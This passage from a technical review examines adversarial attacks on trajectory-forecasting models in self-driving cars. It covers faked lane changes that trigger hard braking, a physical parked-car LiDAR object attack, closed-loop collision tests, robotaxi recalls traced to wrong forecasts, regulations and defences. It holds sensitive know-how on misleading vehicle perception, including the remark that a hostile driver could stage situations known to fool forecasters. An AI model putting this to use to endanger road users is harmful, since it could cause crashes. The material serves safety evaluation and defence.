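The strongest cue seems to be the road user's own recent motion. When Saadatnejad and colleagues added noise to one past position at a time, changing the most recent one affected the forecast most. Bahari and colleagues suggest this is because past motion already indicated the future path in most of their training scenes, presumably since drivers slow down or drift before they turn. A model can do well on such scenes while making little use of the road ahead. The reshaped roads remove this cue. Fine-tuning on them reduced LaneGCN's failure rate from 66% to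 46% without reducing its accuracy on the original scenes, so the map contained useful information that the model had not learned to use in ordinary training.

This result is compatible with the map attacks, in which small edits to the map caused large errors. A network can react strongly to a few changed map pixels as long as the map affects its output, but to follow a bend it must have learned what a road is. The two tests also used different models. Running both tests on the same models would show whether those that follow new roads well are harder or easier to mislead with a false map.

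Forecasting models may use other vehicles, as well as the map, to work out where it is possible to drive. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this because, when they removed irrelevant road users and left the map unchanged, some forecasts broke the rules of the road. If they are right, a model could be less reliable on an empty street than on a busy one, even without an attacker.

Forecasting models also tend to treat recorded positions as exact, because the positions in their cleaned training data are nearly exact. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on noisy tracks without changing their architecture, and radio errors of up to 2 m then raised the forecast error by no more than about 20%. Much of the sensitivity to random noise therefore comes from the training data rather than the architecture.

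## Tests in which the car acts on its forecasts

The forecast errors reported so far are distances, but an ego vehicle does not respond in proportion to distance. Its planner chooses between a few actions, such as keeping its speed, braking or changing lane, and a wrong forecast has an effect only if it changes that choice. Suppose the planner brakes whenever the forecast puts any part of a neighbouring car across the lane marking, and that car has 1 m to spare on each side. A sideways error of 0.9 m does not affect the planner's choice, but an error of 1.1 m towards the ego vehicle's lane makes it brake. An error of 10 m has no effect if it only puts the car further ahead in its own lane.

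A planner keeps receiving new forecasts, so it can often correct a mistake before the ego vehicle has moved far. The dangerous mistakes are those it can't correct in time, such as braking hard in front of a lorry or reacting to a merging car too late to stop.

### A faked lane change that causes hard braking

Zhang and colleagues examined how a planner would respond to one of their faked lane changes. In an ApolloScape scene, a car drives alongside the ego vehicle. Without the attack, GRIP++ forecasts the car's path with a sideways error of 0.18 m. The attack can shift the car's positions by up to 0.5 m to push every forecast made over three seconds to the left. The average leftward error rises to 1.27 m, and in the first three forecasts, the car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's future path. Under the rules in the open-source planning code of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software,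 the ego vehicle would try to stop behind the crossing point, which would require a deceleration of 12 m/s².

An ordinary car can't brake that hard, and the figure exceeds the software's configured limit for normal driving. A real ego vehicle would presumably brake as hard as it could. The false crossing seems to last only about a second, after which the planner could release the brakes. By then, braking at 8 m/s² would have slowed the ego vehicle by about 29 km/h.

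The 1.27 m error here is below Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 1.85 m, as is the error in their hidden lane change. The threshold misses such cases partly because it applies to the average error over the whole forecast. A sideways error that grows steadily over six steps is about 1.7 times as large at the last step as on average.

A modest change in the forecast error can also make a large difference to the braking. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the forecaster to resist the attack, the error fell by 28%, to 0.91 m, but the required deceleration halved, from 12 to 6 m/s². To stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$, a car needs a deceleration of $v^2/2d$. A car travelling at 10 m/s therefore stops within 4.2 m if it brakes at 12 m/s², and within 8.3 m at 6 m/s². When the faked lane change is slightly slower, the predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's path further ahead, which leaves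 more room to stop.

In another scene from Zhang and colleagues, a car drives about 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle at nearly constant speed. The attack makes the car's speed fluctuate, and the forecaster predicts it will slow down. The backward error rises from 0.22 to 2.99 m, more than twice the error in the faked lane change. Yet they expect the outcome to range from a small loss of speed to a collision, depending on the gap between the cars.

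The researchers also reproduced the faked lane change against Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo has its own forecaster, a recurrent network that reads two seconds of motion at ten positions per second. The forecaster wrongly predicted a lane change, and the car braked hard, according to *Prediction-ADV*, the project's web page. This evidence is important because the test used a complete driving system rather than a research model and a calculation.

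These are all case studies, so they show that a false forecast can cause hard braking, but not how often an attack would cause it. To measure that rate, someone would have to run the attack on a random sample of scenes and count the hard brakes with and without it.

### Collisions in 150 scenes

Cao and colleagues went further and counted crashes. They fed the attacked forecasts to two planners, each of which drove the ego vehicle through nuScenes scenes. One planner is rule-based and keeps to the middle of a lane. The other samples candidate paths around the lane and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the car's controls over a short time horizon.

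Each planner drove in two settings. In the one Cao and colleagues call open-loop, it made one plan and followed it for six seconds. In the closed-loop setting, it made a new plan every half second, and the attack had to mislead six forecasts in a row. The table gives the number of scenes, out of 150, in which the ego vehicle crashed or left the road.

| Planner | Collisions, one plan | Collisions, replanning | Off road, one plan | Off road, replanning |
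|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 | – | – |
| MPC | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

The figures with replanning, collisions in 8% and 5% of scenes, are more relevant because no real car follows a single plan for six seconds. Replanning probably helped because it lets the car recover from a bad forecast, but the attack was also harder to carry out in that setting, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

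The collision rate in such a test depends on the planner as well as the forecaster. With a single plan, the rule-based planner crashed 2.6 times as often as the MPC planner. Cao and colleagues explain that the rule-based planner can't swerve around an oncoming car. For the same reason, it never left the road, while the more flexible MPC planner did so in 15% of scenes even with replanning.

The absolute numbers are hard to use for two reasons. First, Cao and colleagues give no figures for the same planners without an attack, so some of the crashes and many of the off-road events might have happened anyway. Second, the other road users replay their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. In one of the crashes they show, a false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and another car hits it from behind. A replayed car will always do this if its recorded path runs through the spot where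 the ego vehicle stopped, but a human driver would often brake in time. The number of such crashes matters a lot, because they reflect the replay more than the forecaster.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A cheaper option is to keep the fixed recordings but give more weight to the errors that a planner would care about. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, do this with a cost function $c$ that scores how good a plan is, given the forecasts for everyone nearby. For each road user $a$, they calculate how quickly the cost changes when the forecast for that road user changes:

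$$g_a=\big\lVert\nabla_{\hat y_a}\,c\,\big\rVert .$$

They call this the planning sensitivity. A planning-informed ADE then multiplies each road user's error by a weight $f_a$ and averages over the set $A$ of all road users:

$$\text{PI-ADE}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} f_a\,\mathrm{ADE}_a,\qquad f_a=1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_{b\in A}g_b}.$$

This is one of several weightings they suggest, and the same method works for FDE or any other error measure. A parked car far from the ego vehicle's route has a sensitivity near zero, so its error has a weight of about 1. If a single merging car accounts for all the sensitivity in the scene, its error gets a weight of 2. The most important error in a scene can count at most twice as much as an irrelevant one, so in a crowded scene it could still have little effect on the average. Cao and colleagues presumably used a different weighting, because their planning-aware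 errors are smaller than their plain ones, and weights of 1 or more can't make an error smaller.

Ivanovic and Pavone fitted the cost function to human driving by finding the weights that make the recorded drivers' choices in 128 nuScenes scenes close to optimal. The function includes distance from the lane centre, heading, progress, control effort, current closeness to other road users, and closeness to their predicted positions. The weight on current closeness was 11.9 and the weight on predicted closeness was 0.24. Both terms have the same form, so the fitted function responds far more to where other road users are than to where they are going. This may reflect how people drive, since they mostly keep their distance, but it makes the function only a rough guide to a planner that relies heavily on forecasts.

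In their clearest example, a simple simulation, another vehicle approaches the ego vehicle head-on. Two forecasts for that vehicle have the same ADE (0.075) and FDE (0.15). One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other steers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The true future has a sensitivity of 0.57. In this example, an error gets extra weight only if the forecast's sensitivity exceeds that of the true future, so the forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path gets a weight of 1.33 and the other gets a weight of 1.

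That ranking suits a test for unnecessary braking, but it could be backwards for a test of crashes. The forecast that steers away makes the situation look safer than it is, and an ego vehicle that relied on it might not move aside. The same problem would arise with the concealed collisions that Schumann and colleagues produced, in which the forecast stays normal while the other car turns into the ego vehicle. If the forecast puts that car at a safe distance, the sensitivity at the forecast position is small and the error gets little extra weight. Also calculating the sensitivity at the true future position, and using the larger value, would catch both kinds of mistake.

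The more direct method is to run a planner on the forecasts and again on the true futures, then compare the two plans. Ivanovic and Pavone avoid this because the score would depend on one planner. That is a good reason to avoid it in a public benchmark, but not for a company that uses only one planner and wants to know how its own car will behave.

When Trajectron++ was tested on nuScenes with a measure of how much each road user influences planning, its most probable forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles with the most influence. Distance was a poor substitute for this measure, because the nearest road users were often pedestrians on the pavement who had no effect on the plan.

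### How weakly dataset error predicts driving

Even a well-weighted error on a recording doesn't measure how a forecaster changes what the ego vehicle does, and therefore what the people around it do next. If a false forecast makes the ego vehicle hesitate at a junction, other drivers go first, and the forecaster has to predict a situation that the recording doesn't contain. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) use the term "dynamics gap" for this difference between the recording and what happens when the car acts on its forecasts.

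Tran and colleagues tested eight forecasters in SUMMIT, a simulator with real street layouts and dense traffic that reacts to the simulated car. They ran each forecaster in 50 scenarios, each with a 50 m route, and used two planners to drive the car based on the forecasts. RVO plans only a short time ahead and treats each forecast as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for how other road users will respond. The driving score averaged three quantities: how often the car came within 1 m of another road user, its average speed, and how smoothly it drove. They also calculated each forecaster's average displacement error (ADE) on a fixed dataset recorded in the same simulator.

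Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between a forecaster's average displacement error (ADE) on the dataset and the quality of the driving. If lower error always meant better driving, the correlation would be −1. Their figures imply about 0 for the RVO planner and about +0.65 for the DESPOT planner, where the car tended to drive better with the less accurate forecasters. When they measured ADE during the drives instead, the correlations were roughly −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. They conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT.

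Those percentages are less precise than they look because they compare correlations across only eight forecasters. With eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the DESPOT result falls short. The percentages also can't be read as shares of a whole. For RVO, scoring the best of several forecast paths instead of a single one closed 70% of the mismatch, and 70% and 77% together exceed 100%. The safer conclusion is that dataset ADE was a poor way to choose a forecaster in these tests.

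Calculation speed mattered as much as accuracy. The table shows driving scores with the DESPOT planner when it had to keep up with real time and when it had thirty times as long. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
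| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (transformer with map) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (graph network with map) | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |

The two simplest methods, which extend a car's current motion, did best in real time. Given more time, the LSTM overtook constant velocity, but neither model that used a map did. Simple extrapolation may do well here because the planner revises its plan so often that errors far ahead rarely matter, or because simulated traffic is easier to extrapolate than real traffic. Either way, the result suggests that small differences in accuracy are unimportant. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, makes a similar point about the Waymo leaderboard, where the top two entries differed by only 0.01 m in the ADE of their best path.

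Tran and colleagues did not attack any of the forecasters, and they compared different models rather than the same model with small and large errors. Their results therefore don't show that the errors from an attack are harmless. A car might well drive worse when an attack multiplies its forecaster's ADE. But the results do undermine the use of ADE to decide which of two forecasters is safer, with or without an attack.

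### Attacks on the whole driving system

Some researchers search for traffic that makes the ego vehicle drive badly, without using forecast error. In *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), the search alters the future acceleration and steering of up to five road users in a recorded scene. A LiDAR simulator removes these road users from the recorded point clouds and inserts them at their new positions, including the shadows they cast over objects behind them. The complete driving system, from detection to planning, then processes the new data. The search uses only the resulting plan, which it scores for collisions, broken traffic rules, discomfort and distance from what the human driver did. Wang and colleagues generated more than 4,000 scenarios.

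The altered road users are not allowed to collide with a car following the human driver's recorded path, so at least one safe path always exists. However, the simulated sensor data show the scene from that recorded path, even if the system would have driven somewhere else. The test therefore evaluates the system's plans without the car carrying them out.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a method that lets the ego vehicle drive. STRIVE leaves the past as recorded and changes the future of every other road user. It adjusts the hidden variables of a traffic model trained on real driving, rather than the road users' controls directly, and penalises values that are unlikely under the model. The search relaxes this penalty for the road user closest to a crash, because the training data contain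 no collisions and a strict penalty would make crashes almost impossible to produce. A further search then looks for a path that would have avoided the crash, and Rempe and colleagues use this to filter out scenarios in which no planner could avoid it.

Cao and colleagues question how realistic STRIVE's results are. In one scenario they show, the attacking car drives on the wrong side of the road to reach the ego vehicle. This scenario reveals little about ordinary traffic, although an ego vehicle should ideally survive it too.

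Neither method can show that the forecaster caused a crash. In an *AdvSim* crash, the detector might have missed a pedestrian behind a bus, the forecaster might have misjudged the pedestrian's path, or the planner might have had a good forecast and braked too late. *STRIVE* rules out detector errors by giving the system perfect positions, but it treats forecasting, planning and control as a single unit. *STRIVE* also used its scenarios to retune the settings of a rule-based planner, which makes sense only if the planner caused some of the failures.

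Rerunning each crash with the forecasts replaced by the other road users' actual movements could separate the causes. If the self-driving car still crashes, better forecasts wouldn't have prevented the crash. This test is easy in replayed traffic, where the other road users' movements are fixed. In traffic that reacts, those movements depend on what the self-driving car does, so the planner would need a forecast for each action it considers.

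### Networks that forecast and plan together

In single-network driving systems such as UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive, researchers can still read out the forecasts, so they can look for the cause of a crash. *Challenger* (2025), which presents a method for generating videos of aggressive driving, describes two common kinds of failure found by manually reviewing some of UniAD's and SparseDrive's failures. In some, the network misjudged where the other vehicle would go. In others, it planned unsafely even though its forecasts were reasonably accurate. For example, UniAD hit a vehicle on its right while another overtook it on the left. Because only a selection of failures was reviewed, the examples don't show which kind is more common.

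*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD in a closed loop, with and without adversarial vehicles. Both networks completed the example scenarios without these vehicles, but adding them markedly lowered the networks' driving scores and completion rates. In one scenario at an intersection, VAD took no evasive action and hit the other car. Cao and colleagues' simulations lack this comparison with unattacked driving.

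*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports collision rates (the percentage of runs that ended in a collision) from NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that puts the ego vehicle on a collision course with a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

| Network | Oncoming | Stationary | From the side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, retrained on generated dangerous scenes | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
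| SparseDrive | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive with more candidate paths, not retrained | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

These rates are very high, but every scene requires the ego vehicle to react, so they don't measure how often such a car would crash in normal traffic.

On fixed dangerous scenes, retraining reduced the distance between UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead and a safe reference path from 16.77 to 1.99 m. In the closed loop, its overall collision rate barely changed, and the rate rose slightly for oncoming and crossing vehicles. On the fixed scenes, retraining increased SparseDrive's distance from the reference from 1.97 to 2.39 m but reduced its collision rate from 10.82% to 7.69%. A path can be far from the reference and still be safe, since a driver can often avoid a crash either by braking or by swerving.

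*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found a similar mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results. Its method designs dangerous scenes around a particular network's weaknesses, and its experiments compare training on these with training on *Challenger*-style scenes, which target no particular network. The untargeted scenes gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on fixed adversarial recordings, but in NeuroNCAP it still crashed in 38.8% of runs, no better than before that training. The targeted scenes did worse on the fixed recordings but better in the closed loop, so choosing the training data by the open-loop result would have been a mistake.

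Unlike the attacks on separate forecasters, these studies usually have the other vehicle create a real hazard, such as braking sharply in front of the ego vehicle, and the network fails to deal with it. In the faked lane change, by contrast, the other car does nothing dangerous and the hazard exists only in the forecast. High collision rates in NeuroNCAP are therefore weak evidence that subtle changes in a car's motion would fool these networks.

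### What simulated traffic and simple planners leave out

A simulator models how people respond to the ego vehicle's actions, instead of making the unrealistic assumption that those actions don't matter. A false alarm will look less dangerous than it is if simulated drivers leave larger gaps or brake sooner than real ones, and more dangerous if they don't react at all. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated traffic still differs from real traffic, and that their simulator's perfect perception can't represent real conditions.

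Attacks can also be made to cause more crashes by making them less realistic. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (2025), simulated traffic hardly ever hit the ego vehicle until the researchers gave another vehicle a hostile goal. A simple rule that aimed this vehicle at the ego vehicle's expected path greatly increased the collision rate, but made its driving less realistic. A more careful method of choosing the goal gave a better balance between collisions and realism. Collision rates are therefore almost meaningless without some measure of realism.

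The planners in these tests are simple too. Those in Tran and colleagues' study control only the ego vehicle's speed while a separate rule steers it along a fixed route, so the car can't swerve. Cao and colleagues' rule-based planner can't leave its lane. A commercial planner might weigh several possible futures, ignore a predicted lane change until the other car's wheels cross the line, or limit its braking when another car is close behind. Each of these would reduce the effect of a faked lane change, but waiting for the wheels to cross the line would also delay the response to a real lane change.

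## Physical trials and the record of cars in service

There is little physical evidence about attacks on forecasting models. The main trial with a real sensor is the parked-car experiment by Lou and colleagues, in which the test car never acted on its own forecasts. In several recall filings, robotaxi companies have attributed a crash to a wrong forecast, but none of those crashes involved an attacker.

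### A parked car that seems to pull out

Lou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's detector, tracker and forecaster in full but can't see its live sensor data. The attacker first drives past in a similar car and records the scene with a LiDAR, then uses the recording to work out which object positions would make the forecaster predict that the parked car will cross the ego vehicle's path.

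For the road trial, Lou and colleagues fitted a car with a LiDAR and precise satellite positioning and drove it past a parked Tesla at about 5 or 10 km/h. The driving software used Trajectron++ to predict trajectories. They counted a run as successful if the attack shifted the car's planned path by more than 1 m on average.

The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, across both speeds and with the Tesla on either side. Randomly placed objects failed in all ten runs, although some of them did change the forecast. With the Tesla on the left, a cruder search, which tries many positions and keeps the best, succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 10 for the full method. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance, but the difference between calculated and random placement is too large to be chance.

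In the successful runs that Lou and colleagues illustrate, the planner usually output a plan to brake suddenly. The test car did not carry out these plans, because Lou and colleagues recorded its sensor data as it passed the Tesla and ran the driving software on the recordings afterward. Although the sensing was physical, the test was open-loop, like the dataset experiments.

The low speeds also limit what the trial can show about danger. A car travelling at 10 km/h can stop within about half a metre, so even an emergency stop would endanger hardly anyone. An emergency stop at 50 km/h could cause a rear-end collision, but the model's input would also be different at that speed. Trajectron++ used about two seconds of motion history in this setup, and in that time a car covers 6 m at 10 km/h and 28 m at 50 km/h. At the higher speed, the earliest LiDAR frames would therefore come from much further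 away, where a small object reflects fewer laser pulses.

The success threshold of 1 m is also low. If a plan covers three seconds, a car that loses 2.4 km/h at the start will be an average of 1 m behind its original plan. In the illustrated runs the car brakes harder than that, but the success count alone doesn't show how often it did so in the others.

The same caution applies to the paper's larger experiment, in which Lou and colleagues simulated the objects in 100 nuScenes scenes with a parked car. No car crashed, and the reported collision rate of up to 63% is the share of forecasts that cross the ego vehicle's planned path. They also classify more than half of 400 attacked plans as hazardous. Their sudden-braking category starts at a deviation of 2 m along the road, which a three-second plan can reach with the same small loss of speed, 2.4 km/h.

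### What gets through the detector and tracker

In dataset attacks, the attacker writes numbers directly into the forecaster's input. In the parked-car attack, the detector produces these numbers, which limits what the attacker can choose. Lou and colleagues measured these limits by trying 500 object positions in each scene and recording how the detector's box around the parked car changed. The centre of the box usually moved less than 1 m in each direction. The heading errors fell into separate groups, and in one group the car appeared to face almost backwards.

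Zhang and colleagues also limited their perturbations to a shift of 1 m in 2022, so a sensor attack could plausibly produce perturbations of that size, even where no real car could drive the resulting trajectory.

Controlling the box in every frame would be difficult, because the LiDAR scans the objects from a new angle as the car approaches. Lou and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking a single moment. When they altered only the newest of the five recorded states, the average distance between the forecast and the ego vehicle's plan fell from 6.3 m to 2.7 m for Trajectron++ and 3.9 m for AgentFormer. When they altered only the oldest state, AgentFormer's distance was still 5.9 m. Trajectron++ relies most on its latest input, and AgentFormer measures every other position relative to the latest one, so an error in that position affects the whole history.

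This focus on one moment makes the attack possible but also brief. Once the ego vehicle has passed the chosen point, the false state becomes part of the older history and loses most of its influence. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the car may then drive normally again. If the planner braked at 8 m/s² for half a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would slow to about 36 km/h. That could be dangerous with a lorry close behind, but on an empty road it would only jolt the passengers.

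The attack is also sensitive to how closely the scene matches the plan. The table shows results from five runs per setup, all at 5 km/h with the Tesla on the left.

| Difference from the planned setup | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 |
| Objects rotated by up to 30 degrees | 5 of 5 |
| Objects moved by 10 cm | 3 of 5 |
| Objects moved by 30 cm | 1 of 5 |
| Ego vehicle's path moved 1 m to the left | 2 of 5 |
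| Ego vehicle's path moved 1 m to the right | 3 of 5 |

Only the drop to one success is hard to explain by chance. The pattern still makes sense, because the detector divides space into small cells. Moving an object within its cell barely changes its effect, but moving it into another cell can change the box in a different way. An attacker can place objects carefully but can't control where in the lane the victim drives.

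Lou and colleagues also planned the attack on one forecaster, Trajectron++, and ran it against another, AgentFormer, in the nuScenes scenes. Up to 31% of the forecasts crossed the ego vehicle's plan. The attacker still knew the detector, which determines what errors are possible, so a fully unknown system would be a harder target.

The trial leaves two other parts of a commercial system untested, sensor fusion and the tracker. The test car detected objects with LiDAR alone, and Lou and colleagues suggest that an attack on a car that also uses cameras would have to control the objects' texture as well as their shape. The test car's tracker could pass Trajectron++ a track in which a parked car turned round between two frames, which no real car can do. A stricter tracker would have rejected some of these inputs, so part of the measured weakness comes from the tracker rather than from Trajectron++.

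Researchers are still looking for ways to make a vehicle appear to move differently from how it really moves. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), for example, studies camouflage rather than objects placed around a car.

### Whether anyone has driven a computed path

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a person or a robot drove a computed adversarial trajectory next to a real self-driving car. The 2022 attack ran on recorded traffic and in a simulator, although the survey of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues credits it with showing that an adversary can drive a real vehicle along such a path. The same survey calls the parked-car trial the first physical demonstration and says precision is the main obstacle to driving a computed path.

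Even if a driver followed the path closely, errors from the victim car's detector and tracker could cancel part of the pattern. They could also make the forecast worse, since the parked-car trial shows that detector errors alone can produce a false forecast. A track test could measure this too if a steering robot drove one car past another that was running the full driving software. The software would not need to control that second car.

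### Crashes that followed a wrong forecast

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, the recall is usually a software update that the company has already installed. The companies write these filings, so the descriptions below are largely their own accounts of their mistakes.

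In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco while another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the Cruise software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the road that the Cruise car was entering. The Cruise car braked hard to avoid a frontal collision and stopped in the intersection. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. Two people were injured, according to Reuters (Shepardson, 2022).

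The police considered the other driver mostly at fault, and Cruise argued that its forecast was reasonable for a car in a turning lane. Cruise stopped its cars from making such left turns and restricted the area they drove in, then released new software on July 6. Cruise says this software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

In March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out from a stop in front of a Cruise car in San Francisco. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid its front section from the car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front as still moving forwards and predicted that the rear would follow, even though the bus was slowing down. The Cruise car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, by the company's account in The Robot Report. Claims Journal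 (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks before the crash and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after it. Most attacks exploit how strongly research forecasting models respond to the latest observed motion. Cruise's software made nearly the opposite mistake by discounting the visible slowing of the bus's rear section because of its assumptions about the front. A search for small changes to the bus's recorded positions would probably not have found the fault.

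In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo (2024) explained that its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup and tow truck stayed pointed in different directions. The company updated the software on its fleet of 444 vehicles between December 20 and January 12.

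The pickup's orientation was real, unlike the false headings in the parked-car trial, but in both cases the heading didn't match the vehicle's motion. The second contact is just as important because cars in a fleet run the same software, so an object that misleads one is likely to mislead the next.

In April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi was driving in Las Vegas when a car crept out of a driveway towards its lane. Zoox's software predicted that the car would continue into the lane. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. No one was injured.

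In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributed the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". A model can reasonably assign a high probability to a creeping car pulling out, but it errs if it assigns too little to the car stopping. ADE for the most probable path can't detect this kind of error. A better test would collect all the cases in which the model gives an event a probability of 90% and check whether the event happens in about 90% of them.

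Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, so it first resumed driverless operation in areas with lower maximum speeds. It had updated all 270 vehicles by April 17, nine days after the crash. A planner has much less time to correct a mistake at higher speeds. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 20 m to stop from 40 mph but only 8 m from 25 mph.

The cause is less clear in a fifth filing, from August 2024, in which Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist came up quickly from behind. NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes: a wrong forecast of the road user behind, poorer sensor precision at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between 2021 and 2023 that might be related, but the filing does not break them down by cause. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's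 conclusion and presented data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but it filed the recall to close the investigation.

The Zoox crash of April 2025 appears to be the latest case in which a company has publicly blamed a recall on a wrong forecast. More recent recalls have had other causes. Zoox recalled vehicles because they crossed lane lines near junctions (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025) and because they failed to detect heavy smoke (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that could drive into standing water (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026), and issued a later recall after its cars drove into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November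 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

### How the recalls bear on attacks

These crashes show that a wrong forecast can cause a collision in a commercial car with several sensors and a full planner. Dataset attacks and the parked-car trial could not show this. In the 2022 Cruise crash and the Zoox crash, the software reacted to a movement that never happened, while in the bus crash it failed to react in time to a real hazard.

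They don't show how often an adversary could cause such a crash. Ordinary road users don't search for the worst input, so attacks could succeed often even if crashes are rare in normal traffic. The crash rate in normal traffic is also uncertain. Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in several million. The count also leaves out wrong forecasts that didn't end in a crash.

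Recalls are also a selective record. A company may decide that a crash doesn't reveal a defect, or may describe a forecasting error as a planning error. Unnecessary braking that doesn't cause a collision may never appear in a filing.

In the four crashes with a clear forecasting error, the companies describe unusual situations rather than slight disturbances of otherwise normal trajectories: a speeding car in the wrong lane, a bus with one half hiding the other, a pickup towed sideways, and a car that crept forwards and stopped. These situations are closer to the tests with reshaped roads than to attacks that shift positions by a few centimetres. A developer trying to prevent similar crashes would probably learn more from testing rare vehicle shapes and misleading manoeuvres than from using a tighter perturbation bound.

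Some of these situations would also be easy to stage, since driving straight on from a turning lane or creeping out of a driveway requires no access to the forecaster and no precise steering. A hostile driver might therefore do better by recreating a situation known to cause a mistake than by computing an adversarial trajectory. Companies can fix a mistake once they know about it, as they did in all four cases, but until then it could affect the whole fleet.

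There appears to be no public record of a deliberate attack on a trajectory prediction model in ordinary traffic. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would be hard to recognise. The log would contain a nearby vehicle moving slightly oddly, a wrong forecast and sudden braking, much as in an ordinary false alarm. Investigators would need a reason to suspect the other driver, such as the same vehicle appearing in several incidents.

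### What the rules ask for

Current rules cover parts of this problem, but none appears to require a specific test of how a trajectory forecaster performs on altered input. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks on vehicles and to test their protections. That approach is well suited to falsified data from a server or another vehicle, but less suited to a car driven in a misleading way, since the driver doesn't break into any system.

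ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The recalls fit that description well, because no component had broken. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, which are covered by cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434, so a false forecast could fall under different standards depending on whether someone caused it on purpose. The forecasting error could be the same in both cases, and so could much of the engineering needed to prevent it.

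ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, includes robustness among the properties a developer may need to demonstrate. The developer chooses suitable measures and tests for each component. Newer UN rules on automated driving emphasise a documented safety case for the whole vehicle and monitoring after its release. A manufacturer could include adversarial tests of its trajectory prediction model in the safety case, but would itself have to justify the perturbation bound, the objective and the acceptable error.

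## Training, filtering and detection as defences

Knowing which defences work helps explain why a forecaster fails. More varied training data should help if the original data contained too little unsteady motion, and smoothing the history should help if one or two recorded positions have too much influence. But an altered history may also be good evidence for a different future. In that case, a defence can lower the measured error only by training the forecaster to ignore that evidence, which should make its forecasts for normal traffic worse.

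### Noisier training data and smoother histories

Zhang and colleagues noticed that acceleration changed much more often in the histories produced by their attack than in normal ones, and based two simple defences on this. Data augmentation adds random shifts, within the same limits as the attack, to half of the trajectories during training. Smoothing replaces each recorded position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, in training and in use.

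Both defences were tested on ApolloScape, against an attacker who was assumed to know about the smoothing and to include it when computing gradients. Together, they reduced prediction error under attack by 26% on average but raised it by 11% in normal traffic.

Different defences worked for different models. Augmentation alone cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, which suggests that the model had overfitted to steady motion. Smoothing was effective for FQA, which relies mostly on the last two positions and is therefore sensitive to a shift in either.

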